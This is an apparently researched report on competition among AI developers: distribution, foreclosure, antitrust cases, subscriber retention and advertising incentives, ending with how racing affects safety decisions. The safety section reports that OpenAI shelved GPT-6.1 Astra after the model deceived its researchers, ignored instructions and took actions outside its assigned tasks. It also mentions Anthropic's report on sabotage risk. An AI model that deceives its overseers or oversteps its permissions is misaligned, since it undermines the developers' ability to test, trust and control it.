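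Muse Wonder, which Meta launched in October 2026, gave the company a better product to sell. Its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored highest on the Intelligence Index's test of reasoning over long professional documents. Banks, law firms and insurers do a lot of that work and pay well for it.

Meta has no cloud business that could add Muse to a bank's existing bill, and no large sales force to take the bank through a trial, a security review and a contract. It could sell Muse through other companies' clouds, as Anthropic does with its models, and give them a share of the revenue. It could also start with its advertisers, for example by selling shops an agent that answers customers on WhatsApp. That would use Meta's existing reach, but much of the work would be simple enough for a cheap model.

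Programmers and small software firms can try a model without meeting a salesperson, so they should be the first to adopt Muse if it is good enough. If they use it heavily but large companies buy little, that would suggest Meta mainly lacks a way to sell to large companies. If neither group buys much, the problem is more likely to be the model, since a leading score on one test may be a poor guide to how well it does everything else.

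### SpaceX buys a place in programmers' work

SpaceX instead bought Cursor, a code editor that programmers already used. Programming brings in most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and an AI developer with few corporate customers would need years to build the user base that came with Cursor.

A company also earns more from a coding tool if it owns the model behind it. In the earlier example, a reseller kept $3 of a $20 subscription after paying a developer $12 for tokens. If serving those tokens cost the developer only $4, a company that owned both the model and the tool would keep the $8 difference and earn $11 on the same subscription. It could cut the price to $15 and still earn $6, twice as much as the reseller. It can also decide which model the tool suggests first and learn from which changes programmers accept. These are likely reasons for SpaceX's purchase, though it's unclear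 how much weight the company gave each one.

Cursor moved work from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's and to SpaceX's own Grok after SpaceX bought it. Cursor already had a reason to look for other suppliers, because it had depended heavily on Claude while competing with Claude Code. We would expect SpaceX to favor its own model, but the move to OpenAI is more informative because SpaceX gains little by sending money to another rival. Programmers or the company's own engineers probably wanted OpenAI's quality or price for some tasks, and SpaceX could not ignore that even though it owned the tool.

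SpaceX's corporate business grew quickly at about the same time. The share of firms on Ramp that paid it for AI rose 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, which is about 1,900 more customers in a sample of 85,000 firms. Kharazian says SpaceX is the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data, and he expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic. He attributes the growth to SpaceX's coding product, its large supply of computing power and Grokbot, a popular consumer agent.

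It is too early to credit Cursor with the increase. Kharazian doesn't discuss the purchase, and a firm that already paid for Cursor could appear as a new SpaceX customer if its bill now carried SpaceX's name. Anthropic still had about seven times as many paying firms as SpaceX.

### When a supplier gains by serving its customers badly

Cursor depends on Anthropic, which sells models to app makers and also sells its own app. A company in this position may earn more by making rival apps worse, a practice economists call foreclosure. Besanson models a supplier that can give rival apps slower responses, tighter limits or fewer features without changing its price.

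Customers choose an app according to its quality and price. Part of the quality comes from the app maker's own work and part from the service the supplier provides. The supplier first decides how good a service to give its own app and its rivals. Rivals then decide whether to keep buying, and those that stay decide how much to invest in their apps. Besanson derives the gap between the service the supplier gives itself and the service it gives each rival:

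service gap = (1/c) × [a × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × n × r / q]

The first part inside the square brackets is what the supplier gains when customers move to its own app. It is large when an app's quality depends heavily on the model's service (a), when the supplier earns a high margin on its own app (m), and when customers switch easily between apps. S is the market share of the supplier's app, and s is each rival's share.

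The second part is the API revenue the supplier loses when poor service drives rivals away. Here p is what a rival pays for access, n is the fraction of possible rivals that buy, and q is the quality of the service they get. The letter r measures how readily they leave, so if r is 0.5, a 1% cut in quality reduces the number of rivals that buy by 0.5%. The letter c measures how steeply the supplier's costs rise as it improves its service.

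A numerical example shows the effect of r. Suppose c is 1, a is 0.8, m is 1, S is 40%, s is 10%, p is 0.15 and n is 0.5, with market shares fixed for simplicity. The supplier then chooses the following levels of service, on the model's scale from 0 to 1.

| Fall in the number of rivals for a 1% cut in service | Service for its own app | Service for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.35% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
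| 0.60% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The supplier gives rivals about half the service it gives itself when they rarely leave, but it has no reason to treat them worse than itself when they leave readily. A high API price also removes that reason, because the supplier then loses more money when a rival leaves.

The model also explains why a supplier might treat app makers well at first and badly later. Suppose an app maker earns $10 million a year with good service and could earn $9 million with another supplier, but moving would cost it $3 million. Once the app maker has built its product, the supplier can worsen the service until the app maker earns only $6 million, and the app maker won't gain by leaving. If moving costs almost nothing, the supplier can reduce the app maker's earnings by only about $1 million before it would gain by leaving. Replit rolled out its move to OpenAI in a few days, so a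 supplier would have had little room to exploit it.

The main weakness of Besanson's model as a description of the market is that it has only one supplier. It reduces customers' ability to move to another developer to a single number, r. OpenRouter and similar software make such moves easier, and most of Anthropic's large customers can also buy from OpenAI. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave competing tools. He thinks Anthropic could be more tempted to do so if Claude Code takes more of the market.

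Besanson's comparison of developers is less trustworthy than the formula. He estimates a service gap of 0.27 for Google, the largest of any company, and 0.20 for OpenAI. For Google he sets a at 0.8, m at 0.4 and c at 1, with 20 rivals. With those values, the first part of the formula can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share, and subtracting the lost API revenue lowers the result further, so the 0.27 can't come from the formula. He calls these numbers illustrative, but even the ranking they produce is weak evidence about which company is most likely to harm its rivals.

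A supplier can also favour itself by steering customers towards its own services. Google plans to let agents in Search make bookings and purchases, according to Rijo. These agents have to pick a shop or travel service for the user, and if they picked Google's own service a little too often, customers would have trouble noticing. A supplier could also keep its most capable model for its own products or a few partners. Besanson accepts that limiting access can be right when a model is dangerous, so a regulator would have to judge whether the stated safety reason is genuine.

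In *The Inference Bottleneck*, a policy essay that accompanies the model, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a way to detect poor service. An auditor would repeatedly send similar requests through the supplier's own app and through its API, from the same region and at the same level of service. If outside customers' slowest requests took more than 15% longer over a week, or the API refused them that much more often, the supplier would have to explain why. The reason could be innocent, such as its own app running closer to the model's servers. Besanson and Celani would also require suppliers to treat similar customers alike and to record how their assistants choose among services, but only where app makers depend heavily on one supplier.

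### The Google search case and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The most important ruling on AI defaults came from an antitrust case about Google Search. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025, he decided what Google had to change and extended the rules to the Gemini app so that Google could not use the same methods to dominate AI assistants.

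Google is not allowed to sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini. It also can't require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, Google Play, so a phone maker can offer both Gemini and ChatGPT on the same device. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include makers of AI assistants.

Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, although he later limited default contracts to one year. The order prevents Google from forcing its bundle on phone makers, but Google can still buy a default if it outbids its rivals every year. It can also still build Gemini into its own search engine, browser and office software. Mehta cited the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for restraint, since ChatGPT had become a serious competitor without being the default on phones.

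Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), US enforcers want the appeals court to overturn the decision to let Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states that joined the case say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Without a ban, Google can use its search profits to pay for Gemini's place on phones, and a smaller developer with an equally good assistant may not be able to match the offer.

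Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). On this view, browsers and phone makers chose Google because it was the best search engine, and Google's payments to them were ordinary competition. That is hard to test while the payments continue, because nobody can observe how many people would have chosen Google without them.

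The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order. Google says enforcers want measures that go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

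*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the courts have been too lenient with Google. In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she too had found that Google broke the law. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. He concedes that Google first won the search market with a better product. Courts may also struggle to separate product quality from distribution in the case of Gemini, which has gained users both because its models improved and because Google put it in products people already used.

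The WhatsApp dispute is about Meta shutting out rival AI assistants. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for business messaging. From 15 January 2026, companies could no longer use it mainly to offer a general-purpose AI chatbot. The change forced ChatGPT and Copilot off WhatsApp, while Meta AI remained available.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule there. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order access for rivals while it investigated. Meta replied that it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers and that chatbots put a heavy load on it. It also said people could easily find rival assistants in app stores and on the web. In March it offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year in return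 for a fee.

Meta's point about app stores has some merit, because ChatGPT became popular mostly through its own app and website. But rivals objected to losing access to WhatsApp, which suggests that the access is worth something to them. The fee could also keep many of them off WhatsApp. At one cent per message, a chatbot that sent a free user 500 messages a month would owe Meta $5 for that user, while some paid subscriptions cost only $8.

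## ChatGPT and the paying consumer: how much loyalty a famous name buys

Most of ChatGPT's users looked for it by name rather than finding it built into a phone, a browser or a social network. If a famous name is enough to keep customers once rival models are about as good, ChatGPT should be holding its share of use and its subscribers should rarely leave.

### A growing audience and a shrinking share

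| Date | People using ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| July 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

All of these figures come from OpenAI. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* gives the 2024 figure and says it had doubled in a year, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives the October 2025 figure. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users early in 2026, but increasing competition slowed its growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Growth then picked up, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the total at 1.2 billion weekly users.

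More than 100 million people now have a paid ChatGPT plan, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's February figure of 50 million left out business plans, which had 9 million paying users that month, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, published by the Chinese technology site DoNews. Including business users, the number of payers grew by about 70%, from 59 million to 100 million, and their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

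ChatGPT nevertheless lost share because its rivals grew faster. The table includes Google's user count and Comscore's estimates of US requests, both from the previous section. It also includes data from the card-payment study described below and app data from the research firm Apptopia, which Fortune (2026) reported in February.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest audience | 1.2 billion a week | over 1 billion a month | not given |
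| Share of the chatbot app market, January 2025 to early 2026 | 69% to 45% | 15% to 25% | not given |
| Share of US requests, January to June 2026 | 70% to 50% | 17% to 30% | not given |
| US consumers who paid, April 2026 | 2.4% | not given | 0.5% |

Weekly and monthly audiences aren't directly comparable. DataReportal cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT had 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly ones. If that still holds, about 1.6 billion people use ChatGPT each month, roughly 50% more than use Gemini. The two sets of market shares also measure different things, so the 45% and 70% figures for early 2026 don't contradict each other. Both sets show ChatGPT's share falling by at least 20 percentage points.

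### What card payments show about subscribers

The best evidence on paying consumers comes from *Competition in Generative AI*, a working paper by Egan, Russel and colleagues published in October 2026. It studies US credit and debit card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records of 114 billion transactions by 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026.

Many people have several cards, so the researchers could miss a subscription charged to a card they can't see. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, to reduce this problem, they kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers. The payments company Fiserv supplied the data. Yao, one of the four researchers, is a paid consultant to Fiserv but states that it did not direct the work.

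In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four developers. Bank of America's customer data gave a similar figure, about 3% of households in February, according to Michigan Public (2026). 83% of the payers were OpenAI customers, and nearly all payers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. People who earned over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

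In the study, retention is the share of a developer's new paying customers who still subscribe after a given time. Egan and colleagues put it at 20% to 45% after a year, depending on the developer. Most of the detail in the next table comes from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026), and xAI's one-year figure comes from *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two accounts differ slightly on Google.

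| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% | not given |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% | not given |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% | not given |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% | 20% to 25% |

In the same data, Netflix and Spotify keep about 70% of their subscribers for a year (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*). So OpenAI keeps a larger share of its customers than its AI rivals do, but a much smaller share than these older subscription businesses.

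Most of the losses come early. OpenAI loses 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, about 8% of the remainder in each of the next two months, and only about 3% a month after half a year. By these figures, the average new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months. The bank PNC also found that subscriptions last seven months on average, and its researchers took this as a sign that people find "ongoing value" in them, according to CBS News. Customers who stay this long can seem disloyal compared with Netflix subscribers, but satisfied if the comparison is a one-month trial.

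The one-year figures are also out of date, because only people who first paid by April 2025 could be followed for a year. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public after that, along with the models that made the company the largest corporate supplier, so its 30% comes from people who signed up for a much weaker product.

Customers who stop paying OpenAI haven't necessarily switched to a rival. They may have returned to the free version of ChatGPT, moved to a ChatGPT account their employer pays for, or started paying through Apple's or Google's app store, where the researchers may not see the charge. In each case OpenAI still has the user, and in the last two it may still have the revenue. Low retention therefore shows weak loyalty to the paid plan, but the ChatGPT name may keep more users than the figures suggest.

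### A new model wins some of a rival's customers

Egan and colleagues also studied what happens when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model. Among people who had paid only the other company in the previous month, the share who now paid the company with the new model rose by about 25% in the month of the release and was still up by 23% in the month after, Kitson reports.

This 25% rise is probably from a small base. If 20 of every 1,000 people who pay only OpenAI would normally start paying Anthropic in a given month, a new Claude model would raise that to 25, and the other 975 would not start. Some of the 25 would keep paying OpenAI as well.

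Consumers therefore respond to releases, but much less than the programmers on OpenRouter do. Their response counts against the prediction that market shares will stop following releases. However, a release also brings news coverage and advertising, and card payments can't show whether a customer switched because the model was better or because they had just read about it.

### Do people like one company, or do they like AI?

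Some people pay for two assistants. Michigan Public interviewed a woman who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini and expects to add Claude. She may simply be keen on AI, or each product may do something for her that the other can't. These explanations have different implications for competition, and Egan and colleagues use a model of demand to separate them. Its central idea can be written as

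value of having both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + interaction

The interaction between two products is positive if each makes the other more useful, and negative if they do the same jobs. Suppose ChatGPT alone is worth $30 a month to someone, Claude alone is worth $28, and the interaction is −$5. Having both is worth $53, so adding Claude is worth $23, and the person pays its $20 price. If the products overlap more and the interaction falls to −$25, adding Claude is worth only $3. The person picks one, and a small change in price or quality can decide which.

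The researchers find that the services overlap more than they used to. Paying for several is still common but has become less so as each product can do more. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes a lawyer who compares the services to the different screwdrivers in a mechanic's toolbox, but the decline in double subscriptions suggests that the services are becoming more alike.

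People differ a lot in how much they value AI, but much less in which company they prefer. The correlation between consumers' taste for OpenAI and their taste for Anthropic is 0.89, 凤凰网 reports, so someone who would pay a lot for ChatGPT would usually pay a lot for Claude too.

That correlation is weak evidence about the value of a famous name. It measures how tastes vary from person to person, so it could still be 0.89 if every consumer trusted ChatGPT a little more than Claude. OpenAI had almost five times as many paying consumers as Anthropic in April, although their main plans both cost $20. ChatGPT's name probably helped, but OpenAI also had a head start and a product with more uses outside work.

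Consumers also seem very sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues estimate that a developer that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its demand. If a company with 1,000 subscribers raised its monthly price from $20 to $22, it would keep 540 of them, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to about $11,900.

A company in that position should accept a thin margin. Under a standard formula, the most profitable margin is one divided by price sensitivity, which here is 1/4.6, or about 22%. At $20 a month, a developer should therefore cut its price if an average subscriber costs less than about $15.65 to serve. OpenAI has added an $8 plan, which fits this result, but both companies have kept their main plans at $20. Either subscribers are expensive to serve or the estimate is too high. Because the main plans have the same price, researchers have little price variation from which to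 estimate how buyers respond, so the 46% probably depends more on their assumptions than the retention figures do.

Egan and colleagues expect consumers to capture most of the benefit of these services unless one developer reaches a quality its rivals can't match. Their data end before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 and so can't show whether either model changed this.

### Habit, memory, a name and a default

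A subscriber could stay out of habit rather than because of the model's quality. Webster (2026), in *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, compares choosing an assistant to shopping on Amazon, where people buy most things because they already go there. PYMNTS's *For Consumer AI, Distribution Is Becoming the Deciding Factor* reports that 52% of the heaviest users now reach AI through an installed app rather than a browser. An app on the home screen makes it easy to return without thinking, but users can install several assistants.

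Another reason is saved history. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and half-finished projects needs less explanation than a new one. This is the personal version of the know-how that Xu and colleagues analysed for companies. The effort of switching chatbots still looks small. If briefing a new assistant takes an hour that the user values at $20, a rival worth $5 a month more to that user makes up for it in four months.

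Switching could become harder as assistants act on their own. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* that OpenAI's Dots, an always-on agent, collects memories that users can't delete one by one. An agent that has handled someone's appointments for a year would be hard to replace, though some people may leave because they can't control what it remembers.

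Google can use saved history to win customers as well as to keep them. Early in 2026 it began letting Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches. When someone who has used Gmail for 15 years switches to Gemini, it can already use a lot of information about them, so their ChatGPT history matters less.

A well-known name saves people the trouble of comparing products and reassures those who can't judge an answer for themselves. It may also explain why many customers of other AI companies pay OpenAI too. Consumer Edge, which tracks US card spending, puts the share at 31% to 48%, depending on the company. A default on a phone or browser similarly lets people avoid choosing at all.

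Card payment records show who paid which company, when and how much, but not which of these four reasons kept a customer subscribed. They reflect only the combined effect of all four, which is too weak to keep most new subscribers for a year. Google's low retention suggests that its reach does little to keep people paying, though retention could also be low because that reach attracts more customers who only want a brief trial.

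The cancellation rate may be falling because habit and memory grow with use, but it would also fall if nobody became more attached. Suppose half of new subscribers are curious and 40% of them leave each month, while the other half need the product and 2% of them leave. In the first month, 21% of all subscribers cancel. After six months, the rate is about 4% because almost all the curious subscribers have gone, even though neither group has changed its behaviour. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving a random group of subscribers an easy way to take their history to a rival, then checking whether more of them left than other subscribers.

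Paying users may also differ from the roughly eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who don't pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools. Frequency of use predicted their answers best, followed by use at work and then by having a subscription. Heavy users are more likely to notice a better model and to follow news of releases. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week may have no reason to look elsewhere and could stay with ChatGPT for years. But free users can try a rival without cancelling anything, and ChatGPT's falling share of requests suggests that many have done so.

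### Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and its dispute with the Pentagon

Two events in February 2026 tested how much publicity can help a less famous assistant. During the Super Bowl, Anthropic ran commercials in which people asked for personal advice and got an answer that turned into a sales pitch, and it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. OpenAI was about to start showing them in ChatGPT. Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers. He also argued that advertising pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription, and that Anthropic sells an expensive product to the rich.

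At the end of the month, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott under the name QuitGPT, and Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store. That rank reflects downloads over a short time, so it doesn't measure how many people kept using the app.

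The number of US consumers who paid Anthropic tripled between January and April. Kitson connects this with Claude 4.6, which came out on 5 February, but the commercials ran three days later and the dispute peaked before the end of the month. Monthly totals can't separate the effects of three events so close together.

The New Consumer (2026), using Consumer Edge's card data, found that consumer spending on Claude had already turned sharply upwards around the end of 2025. That was before either of the February events, but after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. The publicity therefore probably sped up a rise that a better product had started. Daily data from countries where the commercials didn't run would be a better test of how much the commercials added.

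The gains in use seem to have lasted. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new visitors to Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45%. A six-month figure published in September covers only people who arrived by March, so it may include many who came because of the commercials or the dispute. More than half had left within six months, though, and some of the others may have stayed because of better models released after they arrived.

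Under half a percent of the site's visits came from paid advertising, and about 74% came from people who went directly to the address. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't paying per click for most of its visits. Advertising may still have had an effect, because someone who sees a television commercial and then types in the address also counts as a direct visitor.

By April, Anthropic had tightened its usage limits because demand was growing faster than its computing capacity, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). When a developer is short of capacity, more publicity can make its product worse for existing customers.

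OpenAI lost ground to its competitors but kept growing. If it lost subscribers to the boycott, it had more than replaced them by December. Anthropic's example shows that a less famous company can become well known within weeks, but Anthropic already had a strong product when people came to try it.

### What advertising rewards

About 1.1 billion of OpenAI's weekly users pay nothing. If OpenAI earned $1 a month from advertising to each of them, it would receive about $13 billion a year. Its 100 million paying users would bring in $24 billion a year if each paid $20 a month, but many pay less. Advertising therefore makes a large audience valuable even when few of its members would pay, and it gives OpenAI a strong reason to protect ChatGPT's name among free users.

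Advertising changes which users and conversations are profitable. A subscriber pays $20 however many messages they send, and each message costs the developer money, so the most profitable subscribers are those who use little computing but still renew. With advertising, the developer earns more when people return often and talk about things they might buy. A question about running shoes could bring in several times what it costs to answer, while a long discussion of a proof would cost more and attract no advertiser.

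Suppose a free user sends 100 messages a month, each costing 0.2 cents to answer, and the developer earns 2 cents from each advertisement. If it shows one with every tenth message, it earns 20 cents and breaks even. It can make a profit by using a cheaper model, showing advertisements more often or steering conversations towards shopping. A better model helps only if it brings people back more often or attracts new users, and cheap models already answer everyday questions well enough for many people. Where models are similar, a developer that relies on advertising therefore gains more from low costs and frequent use than from an advance at the frontier.

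When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it promised that ads would be labelled, kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and have no influence on them. It said it would not sell users' data or show advertisers their conversations, and that users could turn off personalisation. It also said it would not show ads to users under 18 or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics, or design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend using it.

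Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the tests began, expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to weaken its restrictions. People had also told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs when they thought no one would use the conversations to sell them anything. Even if advertisers never see those conversations, OpenAI can use them to decide which advertisements a person sees.

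Outsiders could check some of the promises by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and seeing whether the answers favour advertisers. They would find it much harder to tell whether a model has learned to end its answers with a question to keep the user talking, because a helpful assistant might also end with a question.

Competition gives OpenAI some reason to keep its promises. Someone who suspects that advertisers have influenced an answer can switch to Claude or Gemini within seconds and lose little quality, because the models are similar. But this protects users only if they can recognise a biased answer and have a better alternative. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes advertising spreading across AI assistants as their use grows. If most free assistants carry ads, people who want to avoid them will have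 to pay, and so far few of those people have been willing to.

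## A shelved model and a dropped promise: what close competition does to safety and research decisions

An assistant that skews its answers to favour advertisers mainly harms its own users, who can switch to another. Other failures would harm people who never chose the product, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. A developer that delays a release for months to prevent such harm can lose customers to rivals with similar models.

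Two decisions from 2026 give conflicting evidence about how much close competition affects what developers do. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, and cited competition as a reason. In September, OpenAI held back its most capable model even though its rivals were about to release theirs.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

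OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and new Sol and Luna models later that month. It planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to bring a major improvement on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

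The model had failed alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, judged that the model fell short. OpenAI later wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

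OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released its first Gemini 4 models in October, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But the delay did OpenAI little harm. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI hardly changed in October, and on 27 October OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra was still only one point behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 widened that gap to eight points, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within nine days.

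OpenAI was also under unusual public pressure that month, so releasing a model that had deceived its testers would have looked especially bad. On 9 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the chief executives of several frontier developers were calling for a slowdown.

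The decision to shelve the model shows that a developer in a close race will sometimes give up a release. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same when the dangers fall mainly on outsiders, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its permissions is also a bad product.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required the company to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not provide those safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

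On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which contains no such promise. The company kept its existing safeguards, including programs that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. But stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote them but can't commit to following them on its own.

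Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

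Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

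Anthropic openly acknowledged that competition played a role in the change. Semafor reported that one executive told Time unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quoted a company statement that cited "heightened competition". Five days before the change, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken first place on the Intelligence Index from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's revenue was also growing by about 45% a month in early 2026, so a pause would have been unusually expensive.

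The old promise was weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The 2024 version went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Still, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

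The timing of one change looks suspicious. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) stated that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue that it had addressed the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic was still examining the danger, however, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

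Critics disagreed about what the change revealed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always given too little attention to harm from current products. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They also point out that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have hurt it so much. They worry most that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced with them.

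Anthropic faced this criticism again when it sold shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center's announcement also accused Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as an advantage, weakening its policy in February and lobbying against safety bills.

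More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and a co-founder of xAI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what a safe company would do. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion on 19 November, the day after the statement appeared.

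Anthropic answers the charge about its promises with the argument it made in February, that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. In April it added a sentence to the policy stating that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. That sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, so outsiders can't hold the company to it. Later that month Anthropic made a more substantial concession by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

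The evidence on lobbying is mixed. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthropic presents its safety views as a selling point, but it also warned investors that these views could provoke "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

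### The racing argument

Anthropic's reasoning resembles a mathematical game that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

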